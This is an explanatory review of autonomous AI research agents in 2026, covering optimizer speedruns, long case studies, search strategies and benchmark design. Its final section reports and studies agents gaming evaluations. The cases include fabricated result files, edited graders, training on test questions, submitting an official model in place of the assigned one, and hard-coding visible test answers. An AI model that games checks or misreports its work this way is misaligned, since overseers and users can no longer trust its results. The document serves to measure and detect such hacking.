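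K3 had fixed the bug, but it may still have been wrong about the idea. In the spring, the agents had abandoned SOAP in their first session. Prime Intellect suspected this was too early, because the agents often tried a new optimizer without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate. Claude Code's later record recipe used SOAP for part of the network.

Agents could also spoil their own experiments. One agent noticed that its program had changed unexpectedly and suspected that a subagent, a helper it had started, had edited the shared folder. It later instructed its helpers to do analysis only.

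### Small simulations before training

K3's toy problem was one of several small simulations that agents built to study a mechanism without doing a full training run. They didn't do this consistently, but when they did, they often understood the method better afterwards.

K3 also simulated the rounds of matrix multiplication in Muon. Each round turns the size *x* of an update in one direction into *ax* + *bx*³ + *cx*⁵, and ideally every size ends at 1. The coefficients in K3's recipe were 3.4445, −4.775 and 2.0315. With these, a size of 1 doesn't stay at 1 but becomes 0.70 after one round and 1.11 after two. K3 searched for better coefficients and found a set that left all the sizes between 0.999 and 1.001 after six rounds, where the old set had left them between 0.68 and 1.13.

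The tidier version trained slightly worse, with a loss of 3.2890 instead of 3.2868. K3 ran it only once, and a gap of 0.0021 between runs with different seeds would be barely larger than the noise. But a subagent working for GPT-5.6 Sol found the same bouncing in its own simulation, tried two ways of removing it, and got worse results with both. Muon apparently does not need the sizes to be equal, which an agent could not have learned from the simulation alone.

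A similar test saved Opus 5 some training runs. It was considering replacing the starting program's 12 gentle rounds with five aggressive ones, and tested both on grids with known sizes. The gentle rounds left the sizes between 0.95 and 1.01, and the aggressive ones left them between 0.18 and 1.20. Opus 5 concluded that the existing method was already accurate and that the aggressive one did a different job.

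DeepSeek V4 Pro's simulation was less conclusive. The agent was testing update rules for PSGD, a method that learns how to rescale gradients. It first required the product of a 16 × 8 matrix and its transpose to equal the 16 × 16 identity matrix, which is impossible because the product can have at most eight independent directions and the identity has 16. DeepSeek noticed the error and chose a better target. A later rule then crashed the calculation, two more never ran, and the agent moved PSGD down its list. Prime Intellect presents this as stopping before a compute-intensive run. The decision also resembles the weaker models' mistake, because a crash in a toy program is not evidence against PSGD.

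### No new optimizer

Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. The winning recipes combined techniques that all resemble published ones: better ways of rescaling updates, upper and lower limits on the size of weights and updates, learning rates that stayed high for longer, and weight averaging near the end of training.

The agents had no internet, but their models had learned about many of those techniques in training, and newer models could know more recent papers. In a few trials with a tool for searching papers, the agents seemed slightly less creative. But in an earlier set of runs that Bakouch described in July, Claude found a paper that no other model had found, and it led to the best record.

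One possible explanation is that the agents were asked only to reduce the number of steps, not to find something novel. A well-tuned combination of known parts is usually a safer way to do that than a new optimizer, which tends to start out worse. The spring experiments count against this explanation, because in one session every idea had to pass a novelty check and neither agent improved on the baseline. Those agents used older models, though, and Prime Intellect doesn't report the same test for Fable 5 or Opus 5.

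People were proposing new methods for the contest while the spring runs were under way. One entrant, nilin, contributed Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that both agents used in their best recipes. This makes it more likely that the agents have a real weakness than that the contest leaves little to invent. The comparison is uneven, though, because many people were working on the problem and most of their failed ideas never became public. Prime Intellect leaves the question open. Bakouch had been less cautious in July, and found it telling that the models had produced no new mechanism on a problem where human researchers can make progress in days or weeks.

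Recombination still produced large gains. Fable 5, working without internet access, needed 204 fewer steps than the best agent in the spring, which could read other people's entries. The benefit for real model training is uncertain. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from such a speedrun work at larger scale, and it did not test the winning recipes on a larger model.

### How firm the ranking is

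For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. Two runs of the same model in the same harness were typically 54 steps apart at that point. If results follow a bell curve and 54 is the average difference, the best of three runs will be about 40 steps better than a typical one. The published scores therefore show what a model can do on a good attempt.

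After 24 hours, Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps, less than the usual difference between two runs of one model. It built its much larger final lead later, in a run three times as long. Given the same time, Opus 5 might have caught up or stalled. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is much more reliable, since Fable 5 was already 230 steps ahead of Kimi K2.7 after 24 hours.

Choosing which runs to extend after a day also favours models that start quickly. Opus 4.8 was tenth at 24 hours but finished fifth. Sonnet 5 was fourth, gained just 15 more steps on its second day and finished eighth. Because early scores predicted final results so poorly, the company may have stopped some runs that would have done well.

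The harnesses differed too, so most of the scores reflect both the model and its harness. Only Kimi K3 appears in the ranking twice, and it did 44 steps better in Prime Agent, the company's own harness, than in Kimi Code, but that difference is also within the normal variation between runs. Most models ran at their highest reasoning setting, while Fable 5's best run used a lower one. A few trials suggested that the reasoning setting made little difference. During the study, the company also adjusted the software that launched and restarted the agents.

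The evidence about the strong models' habits has a similar problem. Prime Intellect identified these habits by reading the records of runs whose scores it already knew, and they may not be what raised the scores, since a better model might both measure noise and choose better experiments. A direct test would be to instruct a weak model to use shared seeds and retest old failures, then measure how much its score improves.

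The ranking does not account for cost either. Fable 5's best run took up about 1,670 GPU-hours, and unlike METR's analysis, the study does not compare that expense with the price of human work. The results may also be specific to this contest. On NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology that also cuts off the internet, agents took about 2.7 days to recover less than 10 per cent of five months of human progress.

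Prime Intellect has a commercial interest in this kind of work. Its *Own Your Intelligence* advertises a service for training models on records of their own failures, and *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) promotes its harness, sandboxes and model hosting for autonomous research. That interest matters most for the claim that Prime Agent encourages models to build simulations, because the company picked the examples and four of the five come from its own harness. It matters less for the ranking of other companies' models and for the finding about novelty, which does little to promote Prime Intellect's products. The company also published the agents' records, so outsiders can check its interpretation of them.

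On 23 August, Prime Intellect's leaderboard still marked five entries as running, including GLM 5.3, which had no score yet. The ranking covers only models available in the summer of 2026.

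## August and September 2026: searches that last for weeks

The longest run in the August comparison lasted 8.7 days. Two case studies followed agents for ten and twelve weeks, long enough to show what happens once the easy improvements run out. At University College Dublin, Safdar and Saadeldin had a single agent design an image-recognition network. At Amazon, two groups used agents to improve parts of a book recommendation system. In both studies the agents made large gains but got stuck for long stretches, and they usually moved on only after a person or another agent redirected them.

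### Attention over channels

An image-recognition transformer usually cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token, so attention compares different places in the picture. The network describes each patch with a list of numbers. The numbers in the same slot of every list form a channel, a map of where one feature, such as an edge or a texture, appears.

The Dublin design treats the channels as tokens instead. The deepest part of its later versions had 640 channels, each a map of 7 × 7 = 49 numbers. Channel attention compares these 640 channels, each described by 49 numbers, whereas ordinary attention would compare 49 places, each described by 640 numbers. The brief banned attention between places, so convolutions had to carry information across the image.

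Safdar and Saadeldin chose this problem partly because it was unfamiliar to the agent. Language models are trained on far more text about ordinary attention, so some of the agent's usual approaches were likely to be wrong, and the researchers could see whether it detected the errors. The agent tested about 100 changes one at a time and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. People made nine recorded interventions, such as moving the agent to a harder set of pictures. They also spent one or two hours a day watching for breakdowns during active periods.

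| Phase | Pictures | First accuracy | Best accuracy | Best, trained three times as long | Changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 69.67% | 95.10% | | 36% |
| 1b | CIFAR-10, with access to papers | 95.10% | 96.59% | 97.25% | 38% |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 81.34% | 83.37% | 85.07% | 32% |
| 3 | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 77.65% | 77.91% | not run | 12% |

The ImageNet result is usable but below the state of the art. The 0.26-point gain in the last phase also came with 20 per cent more parameters.

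### One change and a long tail

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 26.92 points, of which 21.41 (79.5 per cent) came from the agent's first change, adding a feedforward layer to the channel-attention blocks. The log lists this as a configuration edit, so the starting program must already have contained the code for it. The agent was right to look there first, but nearly every transformer has such layers, so the size of the gain mostly reflects a weak starting point.

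Measuring the gains in percentage points also understates the later work. The first change cut the error rate from 30.33 to 8.92 per cent. Later changes cut it to 3.41 per cent, removing 62 per cent of the remaining errors.

Progress slowed quickly. Four of the first six changes helped, and so did five of the next seven, which were mostly adjustments to the training settings. Only six of the next 29 helped, adding 0.99 points in total. Switching off two methods that mix training pictures together added 0.68 of those points, and the other five changes added 0.13, 0.10, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01.

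CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 images, so a gain of 0.01 points means one more image classified correctly. Safdar and Saadeldin did not budget for rerunning every accepted change with new seeds, and they say the variation between runs is unknown. If all 29 changes had been useless and the baseline an ordinary run, luck alone would have produced about three accepted improvements, so some of the six accepted improvements are probably due to chance.

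The agent kept producing plausible proposals during this saturation, and it had no reliable way to tell that the line of work was exhausted. Such stalls rarely end quickly. In *ROAR*, Lin, Ramani and colleagues (2026) pooled more than 900 runs of AI systems that search for better programs. They measured how often a stalled run improved soon afterwards, for example within 10 steps of a 30-step stall, always using a window one-third as long as the stall. Under a common rule of thumb, the chance of improvement could be as high as 63 per cent. The observed rate was typically under 15 per cent, and it fell to about 4 per cent after long stalls.

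### Access to papers

A person ended the Dublin stall by starting phase 1b. The agent could now search papers and code repositories, and for each proposal it had to cite a source or state that the idea was its own extrapolation. The share of proposals that changed code rather than only settings rose from 2 of 42 to 16 of 21. The agent cited at least 24 papers. Accuracy rose by 1.49 points over these 21 changes, compared with 0.99 over the previous 29.

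The largest gain, 0.60 points, came from attaching an extra classifier partway through the network, which gives the earlier layers a more direct training signal. The second largest, 0.25 points, came from correcting a setting for the size of some convolutions, a fix that didn't require access to papers. Access to papers made the proposals more varied, but the average accepted change, excluding the first, gained 0.19 points with access and 0.29 without.

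Safdar and Saadeldin say the agent's productivity depends most on the range of actions open to it. They also admit they cannot separate the effect of the papers from that of the other changes made at the same time. The new brief authorised code changes and encouraged new mechanisms, which might have been enough without the papers.

The agent also rediscovered some published results by experiment, such as the finding that a deeper network beats a wider one with the same number of parameters. Ordinary attention usually benefits from several heads, but here they lowered accuracy by 1.13 points in one test and 0.36 in another. The agent reasoned that splitting a channel leaves each head with too little information to compare features. For example, four heads sharing a 49-number channel would get about 12 numbers each.

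In this case the agent followed the evidence rather than the usual convention. Its finding was probably not new, since the paper's table cites an earlier channel-attention network as a precedent. The agent had not looked up that work beforehand, but its language model may have been trained on text about it.

### Settings that reversed at larger scale

When the project moved to CIFAR-100, the agent reused training settings that had worked on CIFAR-10. Three of them were wrong for the new task.

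| Method | CIFAR-10, 5.8 million parameters | CIFAR-100, 22 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blends pairs of pictures and their labels) | Off: +0.68 | On: +0.77 |
| Label smoothing (discourages complete certainty) | Off: +0.13 | On: +0.30 |
| Drop path (skips random layers during training) | Off: +0.46 | Off: −0.60 |

All three methods make memorising harder. A larger network can memorise more easily, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the methods could help more in the second phase. The agent did not point out the problem itself, but retested the settings after a person told it to retune the training recipe. We can't attribute the reversals to size alone, because the pictures, the number of classes and the network all changed together.

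*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test. Agents searched for language-model training programs that reach a fixed quality with less data, less time or fewer updates, and each candidate trained for ten minutes. The researchers then trained six of the winning programs for an hour without further changes. One needed 30 minutes to reach a score that took the unmodified program about 48 minutes, and it used 43 per cent less text. But the unmodified program overtook it after about 51 minutes, and all six had worse scores than the unmodified program at the end of the hour.

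This was partly because the winning program's learning-rate schedule had cut the rate to 2 per cent of its peak after about 27 minutes, so the model learned little from the rest of the hour. Chen and colleagues then gave an agent a library of the earlier discoveries and let it choose, combine and adapt them for one-hour runs. The result scored 0.9112 BPB, compared with 0.9295 for the unmodified program at the same model size. The underlying ideas still helped in longer runs, but they needed retuning.

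### Writing "pivot" and not pivoting

The Dublin agent's last real success was a compressed form of channel attention adapted from a published method called Linformer. This block works through 128 summaries of the channels. The agent's next five proposals were narrow variations on it, and all five failed. The agent repeatedly noted in its log that the approach was exhausted and wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it proposed another variation. The sixth proposal used a different kind of attention, but it crashed. After the agent repaired it, the score was 0.52 points worse, and the team ended the project.

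Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the keep-or-discard loop, which gave the agent no way to develop two rival designs. A new kind of attention also had to beat, on its first attempt, a design the agent had been refining for weeks. Under those conditions, a small variation is usually more likely to succeed.

The rule governs what the agent keeps, not what it proposes, so it did not stop the agent from following its own note. The researchers also saw signs of caution in the model itself. After a bold proposal failed, the agent made several safe ones in a row, even when its instructions invited another bold one, and its literature searches kept returning to the same well-known papers. The researchers rated how much of each habit came from the workflow and how much from the model, but they relied on their own judgement and did not run the agent under a different rule.

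*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six search strategies on 18 machine-learning tasks, using the same language model and code editor throughout, with 100 steps per search and three searches per task. The score is the improvement over the starting program as a share of the task's full range.

| Strategy | Mean improvement |
|---|---|
| Keep-or-discard, then several branches after a stall | 0.208 |
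| Best tree search | 0.193 |
| Keep-or-discard | 0.192 |
| Other four strategies | 0.132 to 0.178 |

Keep-or-discard ranked first on tasks where many small changes help and sixth on tasks where few do, so it is not a handicap in general. The second kind of task resembles the later Dublin phases. The researchers designed the strategy in the top row to fix keep-or-discard's weakness on such tasks, but they did so after seeing how the other strategies had done on the same 18 tasks, and its lead is only 0.015. These results modestly support the Dublin diagnosis, and only for searches that have already stalled.

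### Two recommendation systems at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks with the method that Karpathy had used overnight. Different groups at Amazon built the two systems independently.

The first system places books in a space of 128 dimensions so that books the same customers buy lie close together. Its score, Recall@6, is the share of cases in which a customer's actual next purchase is among the six nearest books. The second gives each book a short code that works like a shelf mark. Books that share the first symbol belong to one broad group, and books that share the first two belong to a narrower one. Its score, called weighted coherence, is

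0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

where L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarity of books within a group at the first three levels.

| | Purchase matching | Book codes |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent edits | The whole training program | Settings and architecture |
| One run | 9–19 hours on several GPUs | 6–52 minutes on one GPU |
| Experiments | More than 60 | More than 150 |
| Hand-tuned baseline | 3.79% | 0.348 |
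| Work behind the baseline | Four engineer-weeks | Two to three days |
| Best result | 6.90% | 0.735 |
| Ratio to baseline | 1.82 | 2.11 |

The 6.90 per cent figure comes from the best of 11 test dates. The average over all 11 was 6.18 per cent, or 1.63 times the baseline, which is a better estimate of the gain.

The doubling in the second system is harder to interpret. Chandran and colleagues explain that a larger set of code symbols raises coherence almost automatically, because it splits the books into smaller groups. One of the changes in the first phase, when the score rose from 0.348 to 0.691, was to enlarge that set, so some of the gain may come from this weakness in the metric. Neither score shows whether customers found better books, and tests with real customers were still under way.

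The purchase data covered only about 17 per cent of the catalogue, and the hand-tuned system left out the rest. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed the gap and, without being asked, wrote a fallback that places a book by its text alone. Coverage rose 5.8-fold in a single run. However, the agent's instructions had included the statistics that revealed the gap.

Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about eight engineer-weeks. They count the wasted runs as saved engineer time, so the estimate is probably too high.

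### Five failures

Chandran and colleagues sort the problems they met into five kinds.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Fragile infrastructure | A faulty multi-GPU setting ran 70 million text encodings on one GPU for over ten hours |
| Forgotten results | The agent tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions recorded that this failed |
| Stagnation | Five attempts in a row to improve one design changed coherence by no more than 0.008 |
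| Disregard of cost | The agent proposed a model that needed far more GPU memory and did not mention the extra expense |
| Fixation on the metric | The agent enlarged the set of code symbols until many of the deepest groups held a single book |

The first four failures occurred in both systems. The researchers take this as evidence that such failures come with long, expensive searches rather than with a particular application. The evidence is limited because both applications recommend books for the same company.

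Memory decay, the second failure, looks much like the habit of retesting old failures, which helped elsewhere. Prime Intellect found in August that the strongest models gained from this habit, and the Dublin agent gained by bringing back Mixup. In those cases, other parts of the recipe or the task had changed since the first test. The Amazon agent also argued that "this time the context is different", but it got the same result each time. A note that reads only "100 epochs fails" doesn't include enough detail to check that claim. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest storing each finding with the model size, data and training length behind it, and retesting the most important findings when those change.

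Metric fixation occurred only with the book codes, which had to meet three targets at once: coherent groups, a single genre within each group, and a useful group size. None of the 15 searches met all three. The researchers concluded that the goals conflict, and a person designed a separate processing step to handle the problem outside the model. They may be right, but 150 failures by an agent that tends to stagnate do not prove that no solution exists.

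### Prevent, persist, redirect

The Amazon repairs follow three principles: prevent failures before a run starts, make knowledge persist between runs, and redirect a search that has stalled.

The purchase-matching system has a second agent, the Code Fixer, which rewrites each training program to fix bugs before it runs. An earlier version only described the bugs and left the first agent to fix them, and it once returned unreadable output 14 times in a row. The Code Fixer corrected 14 bugs on its first use, including one that would have left seven of eight GPUs idle for more than ten hours.

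Such a check is worth more when a failed run costs more. A purchase-matching run costs about 760 times as much as a book-code run. Suppose the two cost $760 and $1, and a $2 check catches every infrastructure failure. Such failures affected 18 per cent of the purchase-matching runs. At that rate, the check saves an average of $137 per purchase-matching run but only 18 cents per book-code run, which is less than the check costs. The book-code system therefore lets runs fail and restores the previous version afterwards. About a third of its experiments were unproductive, but this didn't matter much because each run cost so little.

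Both systems carry findings from one job to the next in a file that each new job reads. This helped only partly, since the 100-epoch setting was in the file.

When the best score has risen by less than 8 per cent over five runs, a third agent, the Criticizer, writes a few sentences suggesting a different direction. After one stall, it argued that the problem was in the input data, not the model, and told the first agent to describe each book by the books customers bought with it. Recall@6 rose from 5.48 to 5.98 per cent in three runs and later reached 6.90. In the book-code system, a person suggested new directions between searches.

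Knowing when to change direction is difficult. The Criticizer reacted to noise when the team set its window to three runs, and wasted computing time when they set it to eight. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), which describes a research environment for many agents, warns that some agents defend a futile method indefinitely, while others drop an idea after a few failures without finding out why it failed. In that environment, each agent reviews its recent experiments and writes its own policy for when to change direction. The Dublin agent's log is a reason to doubt that a written policy is enough.

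### How much the repairs contributed

Chandran and colleagues report the best purchase-matching score at each stage of the project.

| Stage | Best Recall@6 | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| One agent, settings only | 3.73% | 0.98 |
| One agent, any code | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| With the Code Fixer | 5.48% | 1.45 |
| With the Criticizer | 6.90% | 1.82 |

The second and third rows match the Dublin experience, where progress also resumed once the agent began to change code. The last two rows support the repairs less strongly than they appear to, because the stages ran in sequence and each new job inherited the findings of earlier ones. Some of the later gains might have come from more time alone. The added agents also used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the experiments, so the table does not show how much of the improvement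 came from the workflow and how much from the stronger model.

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, including Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports a controlled test, which both case studies lack. The team first ran the same agent eight times on one problem. The final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and most of the gaps remained however long the runs continued. Each run tended to stay with one family of solutions, which the paper calls an idea basin.

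Their remedy is to split a search at fixed points. Four copies of the agent receive the files produced so far but none of the conversation. Each copy uses about 6 per cent of the budget, and the one with the best score continues alone. This happens three times per search, first at the start, when there are no files yet, so the parallel stages use about 72 per cent of the budget. The comparison covered 13 tasks with equal budgets. Scores are scaled so that the lowest result on each task is 0 and the highest is 1.

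| Method | 13 tasks | 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four shorter runs | 0.54 | |
| Clearing the conversation only | | 0.55 |
| Splitting only | | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The combined method had the best average on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was a code-breaking task, where one long run did better, perhaps because the task needed sustained work on a single idea. In a shape-packing problem, three of the four copies kept the old approach and the fourth switched to a new one. That search finished at 93.9, while the typical single run reached 84.6.

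These results also bear on the Dublin diagnosis. The agents in this test got stuck even though they could edit and submit whatever they liked and no rule discarded unsuccessful changes. Clearing the conversation helped even without splitting the search. An agent's own earlier reasoning therefore seems to keep it stuck, in addition to any effect of a keep-or-discard loop. *AgentDiscover* (2026) likewise reports that resetting an agent's context made it more likely to escape a stall.

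Forcing an agent to continue is a weaker remedy. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), an outer program kept agents from finishing too early. In one case, the agent had tried to stop at a result within noise of the baseline. In another, the extra search found nothing better than the baseline.

Restarts probably help most on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because choosing the best of several attempts gains little when they all have similar results. Cai and colleagues gave three small models logic puzzles of increasing size. Runs of the same model had similar results when the puzzle was very easy or far too hard, and differed most when the model achieved about half of what a standard solver could.

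### Workflow against model

Safdar and Saadeldin did not vary the model, so their evidence cannot support their conclusion that the workflow mattered at least as much as the agent's ability in their project. They also have only one run, and a second might have gone differently. In Lin and colleagues' pooled data, 12 of the 24 set-ups with enough runs to analyse had final scores that fell into separate clusters, so for those set-ups one run's score is a poor predictor of the next.

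In August, the best runs of 18 models closed between 7 and 82 per cent of the same gap. The choice of harness can't explain most of that spread, because the five models that ran in Claude Code ranged from 12 to 82 per cent. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the harness on the same contest by running each of three models in Prime Agent and in one alternative harness. They found that the choice had little effect on the final records compared with the noise. They were promoting Prime Agent, so they had no reason to play down a difference, but with two or three runs per combination they could have missed a moderate one.

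The harness changed how the models worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code, but its records were apparently no better.

Chen and colleagues varied both factors, using six harnesses with each of two models on nine targets. The harness that ranked first with Claude Opus 5, AutoScientists, came fifth with GPT-6 Astra, where it used an average of only 30 of its 100 allowed experiments. A plain loop that tries one change at a time came second with both models and beat several much more elaborate systems. On one target, the smallest model that reaches a set quality, the results in millions of parameters were:

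| Harness | Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| AutoScientists | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| Heuresis, which keeps an archive of diverse programs | 17.8 | 33.0 |

The choice of model made almost no difference to this target with the plain loop, but it nearly doubled the size of the result with Heuresis. The effects of model and workflow therefore can't simply be added up or ranked, and a team that adopts the best harness for one model may get worse results from it after switching models.

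## 2026: raising the score without doing the research

Comparisons between models and harnesses mean little if an agent can get a good score without doing the work. The grading program did compute that score, but the result the score seems to show is false. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a Meta paper published in October, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) sorted this kind of reward hacking into categories and used them to build HackBench, a set of agent transcripts for testing whether language models can spot it.

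### Eight categories

The first six categories apply to research tasks in general. The last two depend on how a particular task measures success.

| Category | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Fabricated results | The agent wrote result files that reported a perfect search score |
| Altered grading | It changed the grader to keep the best seed instead of the average |
| Leaked test data | It added the held-out test set to the training data |
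| Omitted failures | It reported its best saved model when the task required the final one |
| Substituted task | It replaced the required evaluation model with a smaller one |
| Skipped work | It repackaged stored predictions from earlier methods as a new method |
| Overfitting to the test | It forced its predictions to match the known make-up of the test set |
| Exploited measurement | It returned meaningless tokens during a speed test |

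The meaningless tokens raised the measured speed of a language model from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. The program did produce output that fast, but the output was unusable.

Overfitting to the test is less obvious. Suppose a test has 50 pictures of cats and 50 of dogs, and a classifier labels 60 of them as cats, 48 correctly. It also labels 38 dogs correctly, so its accuracy is 86 per cent. An agent that has the class counts can relabel the ten least certain "cats" as dogs to match them. If eight of those ten are dogs, accuracy rises to 92 per cent. The classifier is no better at telling cats from dogs, and the same adjustment would lower accuracy on a set with 60 cats.

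### Luck and honest mistakes

An agent can produce a false result without cheating. Suppose a task requires the average score over five seeds. An agent that edits the grader to keep only the best seed gains about 1.2 standard deviations of seed noise on average. A keep-or-discard loop that accepts a lucky run can gain as much without breaking any rule. Li and colleagues therefore argue that the score alone cannot show whether an agent cheated, and that someone has to check how the agent got it. They consider repeated attempts, the use of existing models and savings in computing time legitimate if the agent still does the real task.

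*Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes an open model with 35 billion parameters, treats mistakes similarly. It counts an error or unfinished job as reward hacking only if the agent uses it to influence the evaluation. An agent that trains on test data because somebody mislabelled the file has therefore made a mistake, although its score is as worthless as a hacked one. Correcting the file fixes that mistake, just as fresh seeds remove luck, but an agent that looks for flaws in the scoring may find another after someone fixes the first.

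### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, which AI companies do for their own models. A base model has only learned to continue text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions. Each agent received a small base model, one of seven tests to improve on, one H100 GPU, ten hours and internet access. It received no starter code or training data and could use any method, but it could not train on the test questions, change the evaluation code or submit a different model. Four base models and seven tests made 28 pairings.

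In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, to write short Python functions. The agent collected about 203,000 training examples and wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test problems. Training timed out after nearly six hours, with 38 per cent of the steps done. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file, which raised the model's score from zero to 28.7 per cent. In the remaining time it trained the model on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3 per cent.

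| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Official post-trained versions of the models | 51.1% |
| Best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% |
| Base models shown a few worked examples | 18.1% |
| Base models | 7.5% |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' score, but much of the improvement came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. On function calling, in which a model writes a correctly formatted request to a program, the score rose from 1.5 to 75.9 per cent. On graduate-level science questions it rose from 8.5 to 25.5 per cent, about what a model would get by guessing. Under the benchmark's weights, these two tests account for about 60 per cent of the gain. Rank and colleagues expect that teaching the format alone could take an agent to around 30 per cent.

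The agents also chose conservative methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, or training on example questions with good answers. Only the Claude agents added reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3 per cent of tasks. Attempts differed mostly in their data and settings.

Scores have risen since March. The ICML version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9 per cent for the best agent. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results from November on one of the four base models. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex reached 36.5 per cent, while the base model scored 4.5 and its official version 44.8, so the agent closed 79 per cent of the gap. Opus 4.6 had closed 36 per cent of the gap across all four models. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official version on function calling, with 93.5 per cent against 84, but was far behind in creative writing, with 13.6 against 49.2.

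### What the audit found

A language-model judge examined each run's code and training data. If it found cheating, the run received the base model's score. When Rank and colleagues extended the benchmark to more agents, the judge flagged test data in the training set 23 times, across five agents.

Some cases were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 science questions in the test, repeated ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to "overfit". Other agents wrote test questions into their own training scripts. Opus 4.6 studied which test questions its model got wrong and wrote training examples to fix those failures. Researchers routinely do this kind of error analysis, but on separate development data. Kimi K2.5 committed a different kind of violation. After repeatedly failing to train its base model, it submitted the official instruct version instead. It wrote openly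 in its script that "we'll use the instruct model as our final submission".

Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs, or 14 per cent, but its rate on the Python test was much higher. Eight of the flags came from its 12 runs of that test, and none of those eight were for the three runs with the base model SmolLM3. If each flag belongs to a separate run, the judge flagged eight of the other nine Python runs.

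Rank and colleagues note that the best agent, Opus 4.6, was also flagged most often, and infer that capable agents are better at finding exploitable paths. The evidence for this is mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored near the bottom and had several. Counting flags also exaggerates the difference between Opus 4.6 and those two, because Opus 4.6 ran each pairing three times and they ran it once.

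At least one group of violations looks like an honest mistake. The function-calling test is available online in a file labelled "train", although it contains the evaluation questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained three of the four base models on it. Rank and colleagues call this reward hacking, but a hurried person could easily do the same. These violations also cast some doubt on the benchmark's most striking result, in which the same agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on this test, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. The judge presumably cleared that run, since a flag would have reduced its score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss violations.

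Another case falls somewhere between a mistake and a violation. The rules barred agents from using OpenAI's models to generate training data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this rule about two and a half hours into a run but broke it around the seventh hour, after many failed attempts. By then the restriction had probably dropped out of the text the model could still read.

According to Li and colleagues, the PostTrainBench team later audited its leaderboard again. The team found that agents had built training data around held-out questions, trained on answers from outside models and submitted official models in place of the assigned ones. In July, it published a version of the benchmark meant to be harder to cheat.

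### Visible and hidden tests

Researchers can use hidden tests to measure inflated scores without judging anyone's intentions. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Agents could see and run tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, and a hidden test might require all three in one query. *SpecBench* measures inflation as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

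These are software tasks, but one of the three search strategies was the keep-or-discard loop from autoresearch. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests with every strategy. Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 points lower, whichever strategy it used. The gap was largest with the autoresearch loop for Codex and with tree search for OpenCode, an open-source harness. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and larger programs tended to have larger gaps.

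Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad, because a program whose parts don't work together may just be a bad program. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from lack of skill. There were also clear exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests in a table. Most important for research tasks, programs with nearly perfect visible scores had very different hidden scores. ASI-Arch's best design had likewise gained much less on benchmarks that its search had not used.

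### How often it happens

Published rates of hacking range from zero to more than half of all runs. The *Occamy-1.0* audit confirmed hacks in only four of 4,352 transcripts.

| Setting | Reward hacking found |
|---|---|
| Prime Intellect's August speedrun | None in hundreds of hourly audits |
| *Occamy-1.0* | 4 of 4,352 transcripts (0.1%) |
| Rank and colleagues, Opus 4.6 only | 12 flags in 84 runs (14%) |
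| Kernel writing, in Srikanth and colleagues' tests | 32% to 55% of runs, depending on the agent |

Differences in opportunity probably explain much of this range. Agents in the August speedrun had no internet access and could not edit the record test, whereas agents in PostTrainBench were online and the test questions were public. All four Occamy hacks came from repeated runs of one task, which the team takes as evidence of a defect in the task rather than of strategic deception by the model.

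Explicit instructions may also reduce hacking. In preliminary experiments with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely hacked when the prompt prohibited it. But PostTrainBench banned training on test data, and although its agents often repeated the rule in their own notes, some of them later broke it. Asking OpenAI's o3 not to cheat had also done little to stop it in 2025. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) examines the harder question of whether a prompt can prevent exploits that its writer did not anticipate.
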